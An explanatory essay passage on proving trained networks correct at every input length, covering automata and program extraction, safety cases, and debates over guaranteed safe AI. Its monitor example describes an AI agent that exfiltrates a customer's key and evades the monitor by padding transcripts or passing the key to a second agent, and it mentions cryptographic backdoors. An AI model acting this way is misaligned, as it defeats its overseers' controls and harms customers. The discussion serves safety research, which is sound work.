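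A high bound from a short proof is strong evidence that an explanation captures how the network works, but a low bound may only mean that the researchers translated a good explanation into a proof badly. Wu and colleagues make this point about the rival explanation, which gave a bound of 0% even though it correctly describes individual units. They also repeated an earlier experiment that had seemed to support the rival explanation, this time on a network that the explanation could not apply to. The results were similar, so the original experiment was weak evidence for the explanation.

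For guaranteeing accuracy on four numbers, running every input is better than any of the shorter proofs, because it gives the exact accuracy and its 140 trillion operations are feasible. The shorter proofs become valuable when running every input is impossible, as with 20 numbers, but a guarantee of 88.4% accuracy would be too weak for many purposes. The argument also assumes exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave bounding the effect of rounding to future work.

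### Average accuracy and correctness on every input

At 99.92% accuracy, the average network gets about 13,000 of the 16.8 million inputs wrong, so no valid method could prove such a network correct on every input.

The cubic proof divides the inputs into groups and counts a group only if it can show that the network is right on every input in it. The groups that pass contain 95.3% of all inputs, which is the proof's lower bound on accuracy, and about 790,000 inputs remain unproved. Gross and colleagues note that the same groups also give a bound for any other distribution of inputs. That bound would be zero for a distribution containing only unproved inputs.

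Average accuracy is even less informative when taken over all lengths. No probability distribution can make every length equally likely, so any distribution must give sufficiently long inputs a small total probability. Suppose half of all inputs have length 1, a quarter have length 2, and so on. A network that is right up to length 10 and wrong on everything longer would have an average accuracy of 99.9%.

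### What limits the proofs to one length

The maximum-finding networks take their position vectors from a table with four entries, so they cannot process a fifth number. The results for 5, 10 and 20 numbers are for separate networks that the researchers trained at those lengths. Each run of the proof program also covers only one length.

In an appendix, Gross and colleagues mention that running "every" input is sometimes possible even when there are infinitely many, provided that the distribution is computable and the set of inputs is compact, a property from topology. The set of all endless streams of 0s and 1s is compact, for example. If a program always gives a yes-or-no answer after reading finitely many bits of a stream, there is some number N such that it never reads more than N bits of any stream. Checking all beginnings of length N then covers every stream.

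This does not help with the set of all finite strings, which is not compact in the usual sense. A network that finds a maximum has to read the whole input, however long, so no such N exists.

A larger position table would not be enough either, because the learned attention is too weak for long inputs. The following calculation is not from Gross and colleagues, but it uses their figure of 3.44 and the dilution formula from the section on compiled networks. If an input contains one copy of the largest number and m copies of the number just below it, the largest gets this share of the attention:

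3.44 / (3.44 + m)

The larger number's share falls from 53% with three copies of the smaller number to 3% with 99. If the network copies both numbers equally strongly and nothing else favours either one, it gives the wrong answer when there are four or more copies of the smaller number, so it can already fail at length 5.

The calculation assumes that positions beyond the fourth would behave like the first four, although the trained networks have no such positions. It also uses an average ratio, and the actual ratio can differ between networks and between pairs of numbers. Still, it suggests that the algorithm these networks learned works only for short inputs. If so, the claim that it works at all lengths is false and can't be proved.

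Random tests on long inputs would probably miss this failure, as they would for the imaginary adder. Among 1,000 random numbers from 0 to 63, each value appears about 16 times, and the copies of the largest value together get about 71% of the attention, so the network would usually be right.

Multiplying the attention scores by the natural logarithm of the input length, one of the remedies in the section on compiled networks, could remove this obstacle. A ratio of 3.44 corresponds to a gap of 1.236 points between the scores of neighbouring numbers. With the multiplication, a single copy of the largest number would keep at least 64% of the attention at every length, even if all the other numbers were one lower. Any gap of at least 1 point would keep its share above half. Proving this for a given network would require checking the gap between each of the 63 pairs of neighbouring values for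 each of the 64 possible last numbers, or 4,032 comparisons. A full proof would also have to cover the copying step and the effects of position, and it would apply to the modified network, not the original trained one.

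## Programs extracted from trained networks

Another way to prove that a trained network is correct at every input length is to extract a program from it, since a short program is usually easier to reason about than a network. The proof must show that the program meets the specification and that the network gives the same answer as the program on every valid input. If either part is shown only on a sample of inputs, the network is shown to be correct only on that sample.

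### Automata from recurrent networks

In *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017) recover finite automata from recurrent networks that accept or reject strings. They use L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton by querying a teacher about whether a particular string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must supply a counterexample.

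The trained network can answer the first kind of question directly. The second concerns infinitely many strings, so Weiss and colleagues answer it approximately:

1. They divide the network's possible states into regions, starting with one region that contains everything.
2. They run the network and the proposed automaton side by side, one symbol at a time. When the search reaches a region it has already explored, it goes no further along that path.
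3. If the two disagree on a string, that string is a counterexample, and L* proposes a new automaton.
4. If one region lines up with two different automaton states, they run the network on strings that should tell those states apart. This either produces a counterexample or shows that the region is too coarse, in which case they split it.
5. If the search ends without a conflict, they accept the automaton.

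Every counterexample is genuine, because the network itself has classified the string. This makes the method good at finding errors. One LSTM had learned to recognise simple email addresses and scored 100% on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. Another network correctly classified all of its roughly 44,600 training strings of brackets and letters, but the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

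The extracted automata were often right when the network had learned its language well. For each of seven small benchmark languages, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds. In 36 of 54 further experiments with random languages, it settled on exactly the target language. But in one case it accepted a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly, and the researchers note that acceptance doesn't guarantee the two are equivalent.

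The faulty adder from the first section would pass this test. L* would first propose the correct two-state carry rule, which fits the short strings it queries. The method would then split the stored numbers at 0.5. From a stored value of 1, a column that sums to 9 gives 0.9, which is in the same region as 1. The search has already explored that region, so it stops before reaching 0.48, and the method accepts the rule.

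A proof would have to cover every state in a region, as the invariant in the first section does, instead of one representative. A ten-state automaton with three symbols would need 30 checks, one for each pair of region and symbol. In the faulty adder, a verifier would find that 0.53 leaves the upper region. The checks would be much harder for networks with hundreds of stored numbers and regions with curved boundaries, as in this method.

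### Python programs from recurrent networks

An automaton lists its states one by one, which becomes unwieldy when a network stores numbers. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead convert recurrent networks into short Python programs. Their method, MIPS, first searches for the smallest network that gets a perfect test score. It then simplifies the weights and looks for structure in the hidden states, which often form tight clusters or a regular grid. MIPS labels the states with bits or whole numbers, tabulates how each step changes the labels, and searches for a short formula that fits the table.

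For binary addition, the hidden states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits. The main lines of the resulting program are:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b + c + d > 1
```

Here `c` and `d` are the two input bits, `b` is the incoming carry, and `a` is the output digit. The symbol `^` gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is schoolbook addition, which nobody had programmed into the network.

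The second link is nearly complete for this program. Michaud and colleagues translated it into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and proved it correct. They describe the result as covering any binary numbers, but the theorem in their code requires inputs of exactly ten bits. The loop invariant, which describes the carry at each position, doesn't depend on the number ten, so a proof for all lengths would probably need little more than a specification for longer numbers.

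The first link is supported by tests, in which the network was perfect on 65,536 random samples out of about a million possible pairs of ten-bit numbers. Extraction can also produce a correct program from a flawed network without anyone noticing, because MIPS rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Suppose a network multiplies its stored carry by 0.995 at each column that sums to 9. MIPS would round this to 1, and the program would add correctly at every length, but the network would lose the carry after 139 such columns.

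MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, all of which a recurrent network had learned with perfect test accuracy. It succeeded on binary addition but not on addition in bases 3 to 7. Some failures occurred because noise put a few wrong entries in the table. Others, such as the failure to find the most common number, occurred because the networks store continuous values rather than a small set of discrete ones.

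### Rewriting a transformer exactly

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts programs from ordinary trained transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. The programs are written in D-RASP, a version of RASP in which `select` gives each pair of positions a score instead of a yes or no, and `aggregate` averages with softmax weights. Another operation, `project`, converts the results into scores for the possible outputs.

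The first step is to translate the transformer exactly into a D-RASP program. At each position, a transformer holds a sum of vectors, with one for the symbol, one for the position, and one added by each earlier component. An attention score is a product of two such sums, so it can be expanded like a product of brackets. In the first layer, (symbol + position) × (symbol + position) gives four terms. The D-RASP program has a separate line for each term and a separate variable for every path information can take through the layers.

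Layer normalisation, which GPT-2 applies before each component, subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. This divisor depends on the whole sum, so its terms can no longer be separated. Huang and colleagues prove that if a constant divisor would give exactly the same results, the D-RASP program computes the same function as the transformer.

The exact program is usually far too long to read. A network with one layer of four attention heads gives a program of 56 lines, but one with four such layers gives 16,201,616 lines. Each four-head layer multiplies the number of variables by ten, and the number of `select` lines grows roughly with the square of the number of variables.

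### From 16 million lines to three

The second step removes everything that seems not to affect the output. The researchers attach an adjustable gate to each connection between components, and closing a gate replaces the signal with a learned constant. They train the gates to keep the output close to the original while leaving as few open as possible. They start with whole components so that they never have to write out the full program. During this training, they also replace the divisor in each layer normalisation with a constant.

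They then try to replace the remaining learned parts with entries from a library of simple primitives. One primitive selects the previous position, another selects positions with a matching symbol, and a third keeps only the largest entry in a list. If no primitive fits a matrix, they push its entries towards zero and whole numbers to make it easier to read.

For finding the most frequent symbol in a string, this cut the 16,201,616 lines to three. In simplified form:

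```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The first line has no selection scores, so every position gets equal weight and `a1` holds the fraction of positions with each symbol. The second line uses these fractions as output scores and ignores the special markers around the string. For "abbcb" with a marker at each end, the fractions are 1/7 for *a*, 3/7 for *b* and 1/7 for *c*, so the program outputs *b*.

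A program for copying a string without repeated symbols is slightly more complex. It uses the search that Zhou and colleagues had predicted for this task. Each position first stores the symbol that came just before it, so the program can look for the position whose stored symbol equals the latest one. Take the input 7, 2, 9, followed by a separator:

| Latest symbol | What the program finds | Output |
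| --- | --- | --- |
| separator | the first symbol, by a special rule | 7 |
| 7 | the 2, which came after a 7 | 2 |
| 2 | the 9, which came after a 2 | 9 |
| 9 | the separator, which came after a 9 | end |

In the last row, the program finds no ordinary symbol to output, so a built-in preference for "end" decides.

### Which transformers gave up a program

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to about 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They scored each extracted program by its match accuracy, the share of sampled inputs on which it makes the same predictions as the network at every position that counts. They considered a program successful if its match accuracy was at least 90%.

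| Kind of task | Generalised to longer inputs | Did not generalise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 of 8 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |
| Formal languages | 9 of 14 decompiled | 0 of 3 decompiled |

The three failures among the algorithmic tasks were parity, addition and copying with repeated symbols. This pattern supports the length-generalisation conjecture because it suggests that the successful networks run short programs. For each task, though, the researchers had chosen the network that generalised best.

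Generalisation and successful decompilation coincided less often when the networks were retrained from ten random starting points. For copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols repeats, all ten networks generalised but only seven yielded a program. For three interleaved majority votes, none of the ten generalised, yet two yielded a program.

In the five languages where a network generalised but the method failed, a constant divisor couldn't reproduce the effect of layer normalisation. One of these languages is equivalent to the flip-flop task, and the network scored 100% on it up to length 150, although no C-RASP program exists for it. The test strings may have been too easy, since they didn't include the rare, sparse sequences on which Liu and colleagues' transformers failed. A failed extraction doesn't necessarily mean that something is wrong with the network, because the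 method also failed on brackets nested at most 3 deep but succeeded when the limit was 2, 4 or 12.

### Exact steps and measured steps

| Step | Support |
| --- | --- |
| Translating the transformer into D-RASP | proof, if layer normalisation is linear |
| Making layer normalisation linear | match accuracy on samples |
| Removing connections | match accuracy on samples |
| Using primitives and rounding matrices | match accuracy on samples |
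| Showing that the program meets the specification | a separate proof, where someone supplies one |

Most of the disagreement between program and network appears early in the extraction. Across the networks that gave a program, average match accuracy was 93% after the researchers made layer normalisation linear and removed the first connections, and 95% at the end. But individual programs can become less accurate as they become more readable. One program for interleaved majority votes fell from 92% to 80% when primitives replaced learned parts, and one for counting fell from 94% to 86%. Both tasks still count as successes because a network of another size gave a better program.

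The second link is easy to prove for the three-line program. Its fractions all have the same denominator, so the symbol with the largest count has the largest fraction. In exact arithmetic, the program is therefore correct on strings of any length that have a single most frequent symbol.

In principle, Jiang and colleagues' model checker could automatically check some other programs after they are translated into C-RASP. Huang and colleagues prove that a restricted class of D-RASP programs defines the same functions as C-RASP. These programs don't use positions, they round intermediate results to a fixed number of bits, and their weights must be logarithms of fractions.

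Many extracted programs are not ready to be proved correct, because they still contain learned functions. The researchers could replace only 19% of the per-position functions with primitives. In the program for brackets nested at most four deep, one learned function takes the fractions of opening and closing brackets and determines which symbols may come next. It behaves correctly on the 11 examples shown, but a proof would have to cover every fraction that can occur.

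The missing step is a proof that the network always matches the extracted program. If the program is always correct, the fraction of sampled inputs on which it agrees with the network equals the network's test accuracy on that sample. Proving the program correct then adds nothing to what ordinary testing shows about the network's answers. Extraction does provide a precise hypothesis about how the network works, which somebody could try to prove.

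Some networks cannot be proved equal to the program extracted from them, because the two give different outputs on some inputs. The three-line program was extracted from a four-layer network that got 99.7% of strings of 101 to 150 symbols right. If each of those strings has a single most frequent symbol, the program gets all of them right, so it must differ from the network on the other 0.3%.

These networks also take their position vectors from a table, so they have no output for inputs beyond a maximum length, even when the extracted program works at every length. This limit matters less for copying without repeats, because the alphabet has 150 symbols and no valid input can be longer than that. There are still about 10²⁶³ valid inputs, far too many to test.

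### What would close the gap

Someone would have to replace each measurement with a bound that holds on every valid input. Layer normalisation may be the easiest part, because one can fine-tune a network to work with the linear version. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that this reduces language models' performance only slightly.

Removed connections are harder to account for. One could bound how much they change the output scores, as in the compact proofs of the previous section, and compare that with the right answer's lead. On long inputs, however, the lead may shrink. In the three-line program, two symbols whose counts differ by 1 have scores that differ by c/(n + 2), where n is the length of the string and c is a scaling factor. If c is 1,000 and the removed connections can change this difference by at most 1 point, the bound guarantees agreement only up to 997 symbols. A proof for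 all lengths would have to show that the effect of the removed connections shrinks at least as fast as the lead, or is exactly zero.

Small inaccuracies in counting cause a similar problem. The networks for brackets nested at most 2 or 12 deep give different attention weights to opening and closing brackets, and later parts of the network must correct for this. A 1% error in that correction would put the balance off by a whole bracket after about 100 pairs. The extracted program for depth 2 agreed with its network on every sampled input up to length 150, but the researchers cite earlier work suggesting that such uneven weights may eventually hurt performance on longer inputs.

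One could also change the network to fit the program. The pruned network, with its closed gates and linear layer normalisation, has a D-RASP translation that is exact until primitives replace any part of it. A proof about that exact translation would apply to the pruned network but not to the original, and there may be little reason to run the pruned network rather than the program.

### Several programs for one network

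More than one program can correctly describe the same network. Michaud and colleagues show two programs from a network trained to add the last five numbers in its input. One stores the five numbers and adds them up, while the other updates five variables with formulas such as b − c − d − e + x + 480. Both compute the same sums because they store the same information in different coordinates. MIPS found the simpler program after changing the coordinates of the network's hidden state.

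The extracted program can also depend on how heavily pruning penalizes program size. Huang and colleagues repeated the pruning with different penalties for 21 networks. For 10 of them, every run with a match accuracy above 90% gave the same program. The other 11 each had at least two programs that passed this threshold. The programs still seem fairly stable, because for 17 of the 21 networks, each alternative's connections were a subset or superset of the chosen program's.

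Two extracted programs that each match the network on 90% of inputs can differ from each other on as many as 20%. Programs that match the network on every input always agree with each other, so a proof about the network's answers can use whichever one is easiest to verify.

Claims about which algorithm the network runs are more fragile. Sun and Toneva cite a 2025 result by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit, meaning the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits. This holds whether researchers start from a candidate algorithm and look for it in the network, or start from the circuit and try to interpret it. As described in the first section, Sutter and colleagues also found that sufficiently complex maps can fit almost any algorithm to a network.

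A network's algorithm can change during training while its accuracy stays the same. Huang and colleagues decompiled one copying network at two stages of training, at both of which it was at least 99% accurate on longer inputs. At the earlier stage, the network scored matches for the current symbol and the previous symbol separately, then added the two scores. By the end, it combined three neighbouring symbols into a single representation and matched on that. A proof based on the first program would not apply to the later weights.

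Finite automata are an exception because every language they can recognise has exactly one smallest automaton, apart from the names of the states. L* always proposes the smallest automaton for its current guess, so two L* extractions that recover the network's language exactly must give the same result. That automaton describes only which strings the network accepts, not how the network's weights store the states.

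### Large language models

Huang and colleagues did not apply their method to large language models. They think it unlikely that a short program could describe a whole language model, because the training data cover so many different things. A short program might still describe an individual skill. Researchers have found that language models contain "induction heads", which continue a repeated passage in the same way as the copying program above.

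Size is a further obstacle. By the researchers' formula, decompiling GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, would start from about 6 × 10³² lines. Pruning in stages avoids writing out all these lines, but the largest networks they decompiled had four layers. Their method also assumes that the network looks up its position vectors in a table, whereas most current language models represent position differently.

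Studying a small model in place of a large one may reduce the work. Sun and Toneva applied their comparison of internal values to GPT-2 models and to Pythia, a family of openly available language models, as they finished sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Models scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average when compared within the two families, but only 0.13 across them. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one mechanism in the GPT-2 models and another in Pythia.

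The largest model had nearly 3 billion parameters, so the comparison works at sizes where nobody has yet extracted a complete program with D-RASP. But the test used 200 sentences of one type, and a high score doesn't show that two models give the same answer to every such sentence. Even a complete proof about the small model would need a further step connecting it to the large one.

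## What such a proof would add to a safety case

Even if someone closed all these gaps and proved a trained network correct at every length, the AI system containing it could still cause harm in ways the specification doesn't cover. The proof would therefore be one part of a safety case, the larger argument that the whole system is safe.

### How a safety case is built

Safety cases come from industries where a failure can kill people. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines a safety case for AI as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular training or deployment setting.

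A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that someone wants to establish, such as "this agent will not leak passwords". Evidence can be a test result, a design record or a proof. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an argument as a rule that bridges the two.

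Feakins and colleagues criticise one AI safety-case template for going straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack. A proof needs an argument linking it to such a claim just as much as a test result does, because the theorem describes the network's outputs rather than harm.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose six steps for developers of advanced AI:

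1. Describe everything they want to deploy, and where.
2. List the outcomes that must not happen, such as the model's weights leaving the server.
3. Justify assumptions about the setting, for example that outsiders can't reach the weights.
4. Divide the whole into smaller subsystems.
5. Argue that no subsystem is likely to cause one of these outcomes by itself.
6. Argue the same for subsystems acting together.

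The total probability of a catastrophe during the deployment must stay below a threshold, for example 0.1%.

A proof about one network belongs in the fifth step. Clymer and colleagues rated formal proof as strong on the confidence it could give and on how well it would carry over to more powerful systems, but weak on practicality. They knew of no formal property that would be enough to show an AI system is trustworthy, and they expected the weakest point of any such proof to be whether its assumptions hold in the real world.

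Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly begin once a model is finished. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights are only one step. The trained networks with complete proofs fit this older approach quite well, because the proofs depend on how researchers designed or trained the networks.

### A monitor for transcripts of any length

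An imaginary company lets an AI agent work on its servers for days at a time. It worries that the agent will read a customer's secret key and later send it to someone outside. A transcript records each of the agent's actions as "read key", "send data out" or "other". A small recurrent network, the monitor, must flag every transcript in which a "read key" comes before a "send data out", however far apart they are.

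The specification is an automaton with three states:

| Current state | After "read key" | After "send data out" | After "other" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | Key read | Clear | Clear |
| Key read | Key read | Flag | Key read |
| Flag | Flag | Flag | Flag |

An all-lengths proof needs three regions of the network's hidden states, one for each row of the table. The starting state must lie in the "Clear" region, and the network must raise a flag exactly when its state is in the "Flag" region. The rest of the proof has nine cases, and in each a verifier checks that one step takes every hidden state in a region to the region the table gives.

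Suppose the company trained the monitor on transcripts of up to 2,000 events, then tested it without error on 100,000 more of the same kind. The monitor might still be faulty. If it stores "key read" as the number 1, multiplies this number by 0.9998 at every later event and treats anything above 0.5 as "key read", then after 3,466 such events it no longer treats the key as read. Tests on transcripts of up to 2,000 events would not reveal this fault, but the nine checks would, because a stored number just above 0.5 drops out of the "Key read" region at the next "other" event.

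Here is how a proof for a correct monitor would fit into the safety case:

```
Claim: the agent will not send customers' keys outside the company.

Premises:
1. Every leak involves a "read key" and a later "send data out".
2. The transcript lists every action, in order, with the right label.
3. The monitor flags every transcript with a "read key" before
   a "send data out".                         <-- all-lengths proof
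4. The monitor that runs behaves like the one in the proof.
5. After a flag, the data does not leave the company.
```

### The premises that the proof leaves open

The first premise is about the specification. The agent might find a copy of the key in an ordinary file, which the transcript would list as "other". The key would then leak even though the theorem was true. People can also write down the wrong specification, as the slip in Jiang and colleagues' printed program showed.

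The second premise is that the monitor receives valid inputs. Something has to turn the agent's actions into labels, probably another neural network if the actions are written in ordinary language. If that network were as reliable as the language model in Mohsenvand's experiments, which misread about one simple sentence in 12,000, it would get at least one of the two crucial events wrong in about one leak in 6,000. This rate doesn't depend on transcript length, so an all-lengths proof about the monitor would not reduce it.

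The fourth premise covers arithmetic and hardware. Rounding can make a network behave differently from the one in a theorem about exact numbers. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proof must also be about the system in use, and Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether it is.

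The last premise is about the rest of the system. The data may have left by the time anyone reacts to the flag. Or the company may run two agents with separate transcripts. If one agent reads the key and passes it to the other to send out, neither transcript contains the pattern. Clymer and colleagues' sixth step is meant to catch problems like this.

A Mars landing shows how much such premises can matter. Engineers used a verification tool to prove that the *Perseverance* lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and programming failures account for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, eliminating every software bug would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

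The same arithmetic applies to the monitor. If the company is 99% sure of each of the four other premises, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 4%, even if the third is certain. A false premise wouldn't necessarily lead to a leak, but 4% is forty times the example threshold of 0.1%, so the company would probably gain more from working on its weaker premises than from proving the third.

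### What the proof adds

That changes when transcripts are longer than the ones in the tests. An agent that works for a week might produce 50,000 events. Without a proof, the company has to assume that a monitor tested on 2,000 events will also work on 50,000. Clymer and colleagues call this kind of gap between testing and use a distribution shift. Many of the trained networks in earlier sections were perfect at their training lengths and failed beyond them, so the assumption is risky. The company could also test at 50,000 events, which would expose the forgetful monitor, but unlike the proof, that test wouldn't cover a later agent that runs for a month.

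The proof also rules out rare failures on inputs the specification covers. After 100,000 tests without an error, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor fails on fewer than about 3 in 100,000 transcripts of the same kind. A monitor that processes a million such transcripts a year could still fail on up to about 30 of them.

Even this bound holds only if nobody is looking for failures. An agent that wanted to leak a key, or a person steering the agent, could put thousands of harmless actions between reading the key and sending it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests are inadequate against such opponents, who may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. They mention that ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

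The most extreme case is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a network misbehave. Someone could design one that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger. A proof that the monitor flags the pattern in every valid transcript rules out any trigger that would stop it from doing so, because a transcript containing the trigger is still a valid transcript.

A certificate also lets outsiders check the third premise without trusting the company. The British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers and run its own evaluations. But Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that developers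 still make important choices, such as what "safe" means and when to stop testing. A proof removes the need to decide when to stop testing the monitor for this one pattern, but somebody still has to decide whether it is the right pattern.

The task in this example doesn't need a neural network, though, because the company could run the three-row table as a program. A network would be more useful for deciding what in the agent's raw output counts as reading a key, but nobody has a precise specification for that.

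### Running a program in place of the network

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose this kind of replacement on a large scale. They argue that neural networks succeed because they learn well. During training, gradients show how to improve every weight, whereas a search through possible programs has no such guide. This advantage no longer matters once training is over, so one could then extract the algorithm the network has learned, turn it into ordinary code, prove the code correct and run that instead. They expect the code to be about as efficient as the network, or more so.

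The code would come with a proof that it meets its specification, and secure hardware would not run code without one. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a 300-line Python checker for the formal language Metamath.

This proposal removes the harder of the two links from the previous section. If people run only the program, nobody has to prove that it always agrees with the network. A program that matches its network on 90% of inputs might perform worse than the network, but a proof about the program would apply to the system people use. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark demonstrates the proposal with the binary adder that Michaud and colleagues extracted from a recurrent network.

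Addition is a convenient example because everyone agrees on the right answer. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples of tasks that machine learning does better than hand-written code are translation, image generation and chatbots. For these, it is hard to say what one would prove about an extracted program, beyond narrow properties such as never opening a certain file.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If that doubt is correct, developers will keep running networks for those tasks, and the risks of those networks will remain. The evidence on extraction so far supports the doubt, because the methods in the previous section have produced complete programs only for some small networks.

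Tegmark suggests that most of a language model's parameters may store facts rather than algorithms, so researchers could try to separate the two and make the problem smaller by proving things only about the algorithms. Tegmark and Omohundro also hope that AI will do most of the extraction. A model could write down its own knowledge as code, but they worry that only a model at about human level could do this, which some researchers would consider too late. Alternatively, a second AI could study the first one's weights.

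### Checking each output

Dalrymple and colleagues describe a broader family of approaches, which they call guaranteed safe AI. Each has three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

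For example, an AI might propose a schedule for an electricity grid. The schedule would take effect only after the verifier confirmed that no power line overloads in the world model. The AI could remain a black box, since the verifier can check its outputs without examining its weights.

Guaranteed safe AI therefore doesn't depend on proofs that cover every input length for a trained network. In a comment on Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Omohundro agrees with the critics that computing provable bounds on a transformer's behaviour probably isn't practical. He gives this as the reason for focusing on "gatekeepers", which check a proof of safety before an AI's output can affect the world.

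Length still matters, because errors in the world model can add up. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. Suppose that the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, and that someone has proved a plan safe in the model for all n steps. The probability that the plan is safe in reality is then at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is 1 in 10,000, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps and less than 1% for 50,000. The theorem holds at both lengths, but it guarantees much less about the real world at 50,000 steps.

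Ammann suggests verifying only a short stretch at a time. In one design, a simple backup controller stands by while the advanced AI controls the system. Before each step, the verifier checks that the backup could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails, the backup takes over. The invariant is that the backup can still recover, so the argument covers a run of any length by induction. Each check still relies on the world model, so a second safeguard compares real measurements with the model's predictions and switches to the backup when they disagree.

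### Can anyone specify harm?

Dickson's main objection is that proofs are about symbols, while the harms people fear most happen to bodies, minds and societies. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would apparently need an accurate model of the human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation is even harder, since a real photograph can mislead people when someone shows it out of context. Dickson also argues that a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a great deal of money, so somebody would already have one if such proofs were practical.

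Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They call "harm" a vague term with disputed edge cases, and say that a rule against a chatbot giving harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. An easily measured substitute might work until a capable AI starts optimising for it.

Ammann replies that a world model can be useful without being exact, as long as it allows for everything that can happen. A model that puts the temperature below 50 degrees is good enough to prove that nothing boils. For viruses, one could compare each viral protein with each protein on the surface of human cells and reject any virus that might get in. This would also block some useful gene therapies, which Ammann accepts. But this check covers only one route to harm, and Dickson had already mentioned another, inserting a sequence directly into a cell's DNA with gene-editing tools.

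In Omohundro's more modest version, a board of experts would list the approved sequences, and the synthesis machine would provably make nothing else. This is quite like the monitor, because the specification is exact and a computer can check a sequence of any length against it. It seems achievable, apart from the difficulty of securing the physical machine. But no proof covers the experts' judgement about which sequences are safe.

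Hatfield-Dodds makes the same complaint about world models in general, that they move the problem without solving it because someone then has to show that the model matches reality. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This helps reviewers of a safety case, who can only examine premises they can see, but it doesn't make the premises any more likely to be true.

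The history of bridge building, which advocates of formal proof cite, supports careful modelling more than it supports proof. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit a better theory of engineering with bringing the collapse rate below 0.4%. But, as Dickson notes, the models that structural engineers use give estimates rather than guarantees.

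The other argument uses a theorem by Kurt Gödel, which implies that if a safety property can't be proved from a set of assumptions, then some situation consistent with those assumptions violates it. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that a powerful enough AI may well find that situation. For a computer with finitely many states, this is right in principle. In practice, the shortest proof might be as long as a list of every possible case, and people can fail to find a proof that exists. A system without a known proof of safety may therefore still be safe, although nobody can be sure of it.

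Monitoring a system while it runs is useful even with a guarantee, because the guarantee depends on the world model and monitoring can reveal when that model is wrong. This weakens an argument by one of the critics, Hatfield-Dodds, who says in a comment on Ammann's reply that monitoring would be pointless if one really had a guarantee.

The two sides partly agree. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for areas such as electricity grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal methods and wants them used alongside other safety methods. The remaining complaint is that advocates use narrow, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but general AI to argue that they are necessary. Ammann's best answer is that many narrow applications could have a large combined effect, especially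 if they secure software and infrastructure that a dangerous AI would otherwise attack. That would make the world safer, but it wouldn't show that the general AI is safe.

### The largest programme changes direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI. It started in 2024 under Dalrymple, and Ammann now directs it. The original plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

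That plan has changed a lot. In an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, Dalrymple said the programme had dropped its machine-learning phase because ordinary AI development was likely to produce many of the necessary capabilities soon anyway, and because the selection would probably have ended without a successful team. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that progress had disproved the assumption behind the applications phase that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. The agency also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems, but existing projects continue.

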